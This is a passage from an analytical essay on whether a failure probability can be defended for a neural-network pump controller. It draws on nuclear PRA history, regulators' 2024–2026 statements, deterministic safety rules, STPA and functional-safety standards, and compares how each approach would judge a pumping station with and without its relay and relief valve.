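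In the European ASSURANCE project, which Kurt Lauridsen, Igor Kozine and colleagues reported in 2002, seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage site. Their frequency estimates for some of the same accidents differed by several orders of magnitude, even though pipes and tanks have decades of failure records. There is no reason to expect closer agreement on a neural network, and an analyst working alone cannot tell how much her own choices have affected the estimate.

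### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the accident and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) · *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) · *P*(not *A*)

Suppose the pumping station's analysis gives one burst in 100,000 years. There is a 5% chance that the analysis is unsound, and in that case the true rate would be one in 1,000. The expected frequency is

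0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00006 a year,

or about 6 in 100,000. More than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the engineers improved the barriers until the analysis gave one burst in a million years, the combined figure would fall only to about 5 in 100,000.

A careful risk analysis can still have a 5% chance of being unsound. Ord and colleagues say a sound analysis needs an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, and they multiply the probabilities of the three. An analyst who is 99% sure of the theory, 97% sure of the model and 99% sure of the arithmetic is therefore about 95% sure of the whole. The paper also reports that about 1% to 2% of hospital drug doses are wrong, although staff know that lives depend on them, and that 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors.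 Few of these errors would change a conclusion, so these rates don't measure how often an analysis fails, only how often people make mistakes.

One objection is that an unsound analysis might just as easily have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated figure is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. Their reply is convincing for a figure of one in a billion but weaker for one in 100,000, where a cautious analyst may already have rounded every input upwards.

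A second, independent argument reduces the doubt about an analysis, even though someone could question the new argument too. If two analyses each have a 5% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are unrelated, there is a 0.25% chance that both are unsound. The combined frequency then falls to about 1.2 in 100,000. Two teams that rely on the same simulator or incident log don't get this benefit, because one error in that shared source could undermine both analyses, just as one faulty sensor can disable two barriers that depend on it.

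The formula also applies when an analysis rules out a failure. A proof that the controller never raises the pump speed at high pressure makes *P*(*X* | *A*) zero, but *P*(*X*) stays above zero as long as somebody might have given the verifier the wrong file. *P*(*X* | not *A*) is a guess, though, and if the true value were one in 10,000, the station's combined figure would be 1.5 in 100,000 instead of 6. The calculation is most useful for deciding where to put effort. Once most of the estimated risk comes from a possible mistake in the analysis, adding a second team is more useful than making the estimate more precise.

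### An attacker who chooses the input

Every frequency so far depends on the operating profile. Fires and pump failures occur regardless of where the network is weak, but an attacker chooses his actions to exploit its weaknesses. Suppose he learns that the controller fails when hydrants open during a pump outage with the tanks at a certain level. He can wait for that level, disable a pump and open the hydrants. Even if the failure region has a weight of one in a billion in ordinary service, he will hit it on nearly every attempt.

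The frequency of bursts then depends on how often the attacker tries to cause one, which depends on what he stands to gain, whether the weakness has become public and how well the city guards its hydrants. Attempts can go from none to daily within a week. If the engineers retrain the network to remove one weakness, he can look for another, so measures that reduce an accident rate may only redirect an attack. Past records are of little use here, since no publicly known cyberattack had caused a blackout before December 2015. That month, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers.

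Analysts disagree about how much of PRA still applies when an intelligent attacker can cause the failure. Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008) that the probability of an attack is not a fixed input, because the attacker responds to the defences and may respond to the analysis itself. Barry Ezell and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), defended using probabilities alongside methods that model the attacker's choices.

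Both positions allow for a conditional probability. The pumping station's analyst can state the chance that the main bursts if an attacker feeds the controller the worst possible input. With a relay and a relief valve that the attacker can't reach, that chance is 1 in 10,000 per attempt. She can report it beside the accident frequency, but she can't add the two because she has no defensible estimate of attempts per year with which to convert the probability to a frequency.

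### Reactor estimates and the accident record

Nuclear power is the only field with enough PRAs and enough operating years to compare predictions with accidents. By 2026 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, so about one should have occurred. The usual count is five damaged cores in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi.

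Whether this refutes the estimate depends on how accidents are counted. If the true average were one, chance alone would produce three or more accidents about 8% of the time, which is unusual but not conclusive, and five or more only 0.4% of the time. Three is the better number for this test because the same tsunami struck all three Fukushima reactors, so their meltdowns were not independent. Lower estimates fit the record less well. At one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 0.1%. Some counts also include partial melting at small early reactors, such as Fermi 1 in 1966 and Lucens in 1969, which widens the gap between the estimates and the record.

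Suvrat Raju made a fuller comparison using Bayesian methods in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016). He concluded that the accident record rules out the industry's estimates of accident frequency at a very high level of confidence, even if safety standards differed between regions and changed over time.

Defenders of PRA object that each study describes one plant. Nobody had calculated a comparable figure for Chernobyl, whose design differed greatly from that of Western reactors, and operators have changed their plants after each accident. Many studies also covered only failures that begin inside the plant, so a tsunami doesn't show that their estimates were wrong. This last point is correct, but it weakens the case for PRA. A study that omits floods may accurately estimate the probability of every accident sequence it lists, but people outside the field will read its total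 as the chance of a meltdown. The accident record is therefore better evidence that studies omit sequences than that they use wrong failure rates for pumps and valves.

Risk estimates based on near misses can also be misleading. In 1982 Joseph Minarick and Charles Kukielka estimated the US rate of severe core damage from reported events of 1969 to 1979 that could have led to it. Their estimate of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years was at least 30 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure, and the industry's own institute disputed it as far too high. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without severe core damage, although about seven cases would be expected at the lower rate. Either the estimate was too high or the changes made after Three Mile Island worked, and we can't tell which from the accident record alone.

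## Whether a failure probability can be defended

Every risk calculation for the pumping station needs a value for *p*, the probability that the learned controller issues an unsafe command when a disturbance arises. Some regulators and safety engineers doubt that anyone can defend such a number.

### The regulators' statement and what followed

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) wrote in a joint paper that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They concluded that such a component is hard to trust with any function that needs a stated level of integrity. The integrity may have to come from the architecture instead, for example from a conventional device that limits the AI's output or an independent system that copes with its failures. The quoted sentence appears in a section on documenting safety,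 and the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance.

The regulators argue that engineers can't trace an AI system's output back to its inputs, and that the usual software checks may not be able to quantify all its errors. They add that earlier test results soon become obsolete if a system keeps learning, but the station's network is frozen, so this doesn't apply to it.

Taken literally, the regulators' sentence is too strong, because the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on *p* after 1,500 disturbances without an error, as long as those disturbances resemble real service. The regulators more plausibly mean that no method produces a figure they would accept for an AI component in a nuclear plant.

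The British regulator has since commissioned more research from Adelard, which judged in March 2026 that an AI component currently can't achieve the same reliability as conventional software, measured as a probability of failure on demand or per year. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report, rates the risk of an AI component by how badly its failure would affect safety functions and whether a monitor or a person could detect the failure. It leaves out the frequency of failure because this may be hard to determine.

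ONR also completed a seven-month project with nuclear companies on AI that classifies images. The resulting report, *Regulatory sandboxing* (ONR, 2026), found no fundamental conflict between the two proposed uses and existing British rules. According to the report, established risk-assessment methods still work for systems that contain AI, and there are signs that a suitable architecture may make some of these systems adequately safe. But researchers have not yet found a suitable way to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences. The report isn't a formal regulatory position, and neither project controlled a plant.

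The three regulators do not seem to have withdrawn the 2024 statement in any later document. ONR is chairing work for the International Atomic Energy Agency on a technical document about AI safety and security, which was still in preparation in April 2026.

### Four objections to using a number

**The operating profile is unknown.** A failure probability depends on both the controller and its operating profile, the situations it will meet. The station's log shows how often pumps drop out, but it dates from years when another controller ran the station. If the new controller saves electricity by letting the tanks run low in the afternoon, any fire then will occur in a state that used to be rare. The controller will have changed its own operating profile, which the old log doesn't cover.

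The engineers can reply that they don't need the whole profile. The city allows 0.1 unsafe commands a year. In the earlier example, the controller mishandles 5% of the cases in which hydrants open while a pump is out, and all other disturbances produce 0.025 unsafe commands a year. That leaves 0.075 for this combination, so the controller meets the limit if the combination arises no more than 1.5 times a year on average. The station can count these cases and withdraw the controller if they become too frequent.

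The figure of 5% is only an assumption, because nobody can map the failure region. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values because they can predict what the program does between them. Adelard observes that this approach may not work for AI, whose errors can lie far from any expected boundary. If so, an AI's correct responses to two situations are weak evidence of how it will respond to a situation between them.

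Random sampling doesn't require a map of the failure region, however. An inspector who draws 1,500 bolts at random from a warehouse and finds no bad ones can put an upper bound on the share of bad bolts without knowing which shelves they are on. Testing the controller on random disturbances bounds the probability of the failure region in the same way, whatever the region's shape. But the engineers have to draw those disturbances from the real profile, which they don't know. The reply about sampling works only if the profile is known, and the reply about the profile works only if the error rates are known, so the two objections are stronger together than separately.

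**The list of failure modes is incomplete.** Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that PRA works well when analysts can identify the bad outcomes and mainly have to estimate their probabilities. It is hard to apply when nobody can list the possible outcomes. ONR notes that if the requirements for an AI system are incomplete, a risk assessment has no clear reference point for what counts as a failure. The slow pressure swings that crack the station's pipe meet every written requirement, so an analyst could easily leave them out and report a total failure probability that is too low.

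Other methods also miss failures that nobody has thought of. An engineer who hasn't considered pipe fatigue, for example, won't write a safety rule against pressure swings. But a total failure probability is easier to mistake for a complete answer than a list of rules, as the reactor studies that omitted floods showed. The analyst can state which sequences her total covers, but she can't correct it for the ones she missed.

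**People will treat a weak number as a strong one.** Suppose the analyst guesses that *p* is 0.002 and, in the event tree, multiplies it by the relay's 0.01, which is based on records of many similar relays. The product doesn't show that the relay's figure is much better supported than hers. She also knows that 0.002 is the highest value that passes, which gives her a reason to choose it. A consultant may later copy her 0.002 into another city's assessment without saying how she chose it.

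Leaving out the number doesn't solve this problem, because a fault tree with no entry for an unsafe command treats the controller as perfect. Words can mislead readers too. One table in the route map rates AI that only advises operators as "low" risk, while the text beside it warns that such a system could pose a high risk if it misled operators during critical work. Someone who copies only the table will lose the warning. The best protection is to record the evidence for each number beside it, and to have someone other than the analyst check it.

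### Safety without failure rates

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, starts from safety constraints instead of failure rates. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when a system fails to enforce the constraints that keep it safe, whether or not any component has failed. She considers high reliability neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, the Airbus braking software at Warsaw worked as designed but still kept the brakes off.

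At the pumping station, one constraint might be that the pressure in the main stays below 12 bar. The engineers would use STPA to find how the station could violate this constraint, and then change the design. They would also ask who maintains the relief valve and whether managers would notice if maintenance stopped. At the Bhopal pesticide plant in India in 1984, a refrigeration unit, a gas scrubber and a flare tower should have helped contain a toxic leak, but none of them was fully ready at the time. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities would have given too small a number, because the calculation would have left out the management decisions that weakened all three.

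The difficulty with this approach is knowing when to stop adding safeguards. A relief valve that opens 99 times out of 100 enforces the constraint imperfectly, and so does a second valve. Leveson's method can show which constraints lack protection, but a city with a limited budget also has to decide how much protection is enough. A supporter could answer that a poor estimate of *p* wouldn't settle this either, and that engineers should spend their time improving the design instead.

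Deterministic rules specify in advance which failures a plant must survive. Under the single-failure criterion, a reactor's safety systems must still work if any one component fails. Since 1993 the NRC has also required designers of digital protection systems to assume that a shared fault disables the system, and to show that other means would keep the plant safe. In 2023 its commissioners allowed designers to use risk-based arguments as well.

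A similar rule for the pumping station might assume that the controller issues the worst possible command and that one barrier fails. The station passes because the other barrier still protects the main. The engineers can show this without any information about the network, and the result still holds after retraining if the relay and valve can handle the fastest pressure rise the pumps can cause.

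However, the rule does not account for how often the controller fails. A controller that issued an unsafe command at every disturbance would pass the same test, although the main would then burst 500 times as often as the city tolerates. The rule also contains a judgement of likelihood, because it assumes one failed barrier and not two in the belief that double failures are rare. Its writers made that judgement in advance for every plant.

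Gutfraind and Bier draw on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from fields such as engineering, medicine and military science. Gutfraind published it in 2023 for use in any field, and the 2025 paper applies it to systems built on large language models. The table illustrates the catalogue's five classes with possible measures at the pumping station.

| Class | Purpose | Possible measure at the station |
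|---|---|---|
| Structural | Make the system withstand surprises | A deliberately weak section of pipe over a drainage channel |
| Reactive | Detect trouble and respond early | A leak detector that closes valves on both sides of a break |
| Formal | Find risks by a set procedure | A fault tree without probabilities |
| Adversarial | Protect against someone who adapts | A decoy control computer that reveals an intruder |
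| Multi-stage | Learn before committing | A trial at one small station first |

The evidence for the catalogue is thin. When researchers applied it to an existing language-model system that sometimes made up facts, they judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and found that the team had already considered or adopted another 31%. The catalogue therefore produces ideas, but these figures don't measure how much those ideas reduce the risk.

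The catalogue also includes a probabilistic strategy, which is to choose between actions using the estimated probabilities of their outcomes. Gutfraind and Bier recommend moving towards probabilistic methods as data accumulate, since these may lead to cheaper ways to reduce risk. They also warn that overlapping safety systems can create new failures, as happened at Three Mile Island. An engineer who keeps adding safeguards could therefore make the plant more dangerous, and the catalogue contains no guidance on when to stop.

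### The case for a number

A city that switches on a learned controller has decided that the harm is unlikely enough to accept. It is acting as if *p* were at most 0.002 if the station has its relay and relief valve, or at most 2 in ten million if it has neither. Once an analyst writes down the second figure, anyone can ask what evidence supports it, and nobody at the station will have an answer. The city's decision would be much harder to challenge if the controller had only been described as "highly reliable".

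George Apostolakis, who later became an NRC commissioner, argued more broadly in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004) that a PRA examines thousands of combinations of failures, shows which ones matter most, and exposes uncertainty that other methods leave hidden. He also wrote that decision-makers should never rely on a PRA alone, and he listed software failures among the things PRAs handle poorly. His argument supports including the controller in a PRA but does little to justify any particular value of *p*.

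Sceptics of failure probabilities also make judgements of likelihood. The regulators' joint paper describes an AI system that takes over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed container for handling radioactive material. The regulators suggest that the risk of the AI damaging the container may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose for workers. That comparison requires some idea of how likely the damage is.

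Adelard says a safety case for a system with AI can claim that the system tolerates any failure of the AI, that other components prevent the harm, or that the AI prevents greater risks than it creates. The last claim compares two risks, so it has to account for likelihood. The claim about other components also depends on *p*, the probability that the controller fails at a disturbance. If the controller fails at every disturbance, the barriers together must fail no more than 2 times in 10 million. If *p* is 0.002, they must fail no more than once in 10,000 times, which the relay and valve already achieve.

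However, approving the controller commits the city only to the claim that *p* is below 0.002. The decision would be the same whether *p* were 0.0019 or 0.00001, so the city has to defend an upper bound on *p* but not a best estimate.

### Claiming only an upper bound

A middle view is that the analyst should start with a *p* of 1 and lower it only as far as the evidence allows, never entering a best guess. She might lower it after a long run of disturbances without an error, or by using conservative Bayesian inference with its least favourable prior. The objection that a poorly supported number will be mistaken for a well-supported one is then much weaker, because a lack of evidence makes the controller look worse.

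Nuclear engineers apply similar caution to conventional software. IEC 61513, an international standard for instrumentation and control in nuclear plants, suggests that operators claim no better than about one failure in 10,000 demands for a single system that contains software, even if its developers met the strictest criteria. The pumping station without barriers needs a *p* 500 times lower. Its design would be indefensible even with conventional software, and a neural network makes it harder to justify.

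Ranking risks by their upper bounds can mislead. In the hypothetical chemical plant described earlier, a controller with a true *p* of 0.0001 contributes 0.1% of the risk. If the analyst uses an upper bound of 1 instead, the controller appears to contribute 91%. Managers might then spend their safety budget on the controller while old valves cause nearly all the accidents. The analyst can avoid this by using the bound to decide whether the plant is acceptable and a range of plausible values to decide where to spend money.

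A bound from testing also depends on the operating profile, so the first two objections still apply. Only a *p* of 1 requires no assumptions about how the network behaves.

### What standards accept in 2026

Under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, engineers calculate failure rates for hardware, whose parts wear out at random. For software, they mainly have to show that they used suitable methods of specification, design and testing, with stricter methods expected at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). An annex does describe statistical testing for software. It uses much the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule, so 300 demands without a failure support a failure probability below 0.01 with 95% confidence. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

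ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, deals with AI and functional safety directly. It is a technical report, so it describes options without imposing requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how far engineers can apply existing safety standards:

- In Class I, existing standards are enough.
- In Class II, they are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and methods for achieving them.
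- In Class III, engineers can't yet identify such properties and methods.

A pump controller based on a small neural network would probably belong in Class II. The report also grades AI by its role and has a separate usage level for AI with an indirect effect. The station's controller has this kind of effect because it lies outside the safety functions but affects how often the relay and valve have to act.

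The committee has been drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Adelard's March 2026 overview of international standards lists the 2024 report but not the successor. In its route map, Adelard considers AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessing a deployed system.

British nuclear regulators expect two kinds of evidence for any computer-based safety system. One is "production excellence", meaning that the developers followed good practice from specification to final tests. The other is independent checks on the finished product. Adelard finds both hard to provide for AI. Developers don't agree on what good practice is, and following it wouldn't remove faults as reliably as it does in conventional software. Independent testers usually have to treat the network as a black box.

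Adelard proposes that a safety case show that the training and test data are relevant to the application, have integrity, and provide sufficient coverage. For example, a pump controller's data would have to include accident conditions and failed sensors. ONR expects that each application will probably need its own framework of evidence in the near term, in proportion to the AI's role and contribution to risk.

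In the United States, the Southwest Research Institute reviewed the NRC's rules for conflicts with AI. NEI Magazine reports that the institute found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides, mostly in text written for tasks done by people, such as periodic testing. It considered the guides on safety software adequate for AI but thought they might need additions. Most regulations let engineers choose their method of calculation. Exceptions include the rules on emergency core cooling, which require physics-based models. The institute also called for designs that detect inputs unlike the training data and stop wrong outputs from spreading.

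None of these documents specifies what value of *p* a neural network must achieve, or how much testing would prove that it had done so. An operator in 2026 can most easily defend a system in which conventional equipment provides the protection, because the existing standards apply to that equipment in full.

### The station with and without its barriers

The five approaches would probably lead to the following decisions about the pumping station.

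| Approach | With relay and relief valve | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate in a PRA | Accept if the evidence makes a *p* below 0.002 credible | Reject: nobody can support 2 in ten million |
| Upper bound only | Wait for 1,500 clean disturbances, or add a barrier | Reject: the bound is far too high |
| Deterministic rule | Accept: the main survives a bad command and one failed barrier | Reject: one bad command bursts the main |
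| Safety constraints | Accept once something other than the network enforces each constraint | Reject: only the network limits the pressure |
| Non-probabilistic strategies | Accept after a trial, with a fallback controller | Reject: the main has no layers of defence |

The unprotected station is unacceptable under all five approaches, and none of them requires an exact value of *p* to show this. They would also lead to much of the same engineering at the protected station. The relay needs its own sensor, crews have to test both barriers, and someone has to reassess the station after a change to the pumps. An analyst using any of the five could miss the slow pressure swings. Leveson's approach gives her the best chance of noticing them, because it covers how the whole station could damage the pipe as well as how a component could fail.

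The approaches differ on the first day of operation. The deterministic rule allows the protected station to start at once. An analyst who accepts only upper bounds has no test results yet, so she must assume that the main could burst as often as once in 200 years. After two years and 100 disturbances without an error, her bound on *p* is 0.03, and the corresponding burst frequency is still 15 times the city's limit.

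As a compromise, ONR's report suggests adding protective measures during commissioning and early operation until engineers understand the risks better. At the station, a temporary mechanical limit on pump speed could keep the pressure below 12 bar whatever the controller commands. The pumps might then be too weak for a large fire, so the city would need tankers on call.

They also disagree about whether to buy a permanent third barrier. If the barrier fails once in 500 demands, it would prevent about 7 bursts in a million years when *p* is 0.0015 and about 500 when *p* is 0.1. The deterministic rule doesn't distinguish between these cases, because the station already passes. A city choosing between this barrier and a second water main for its hospital needs at least a rough idea of *p*.
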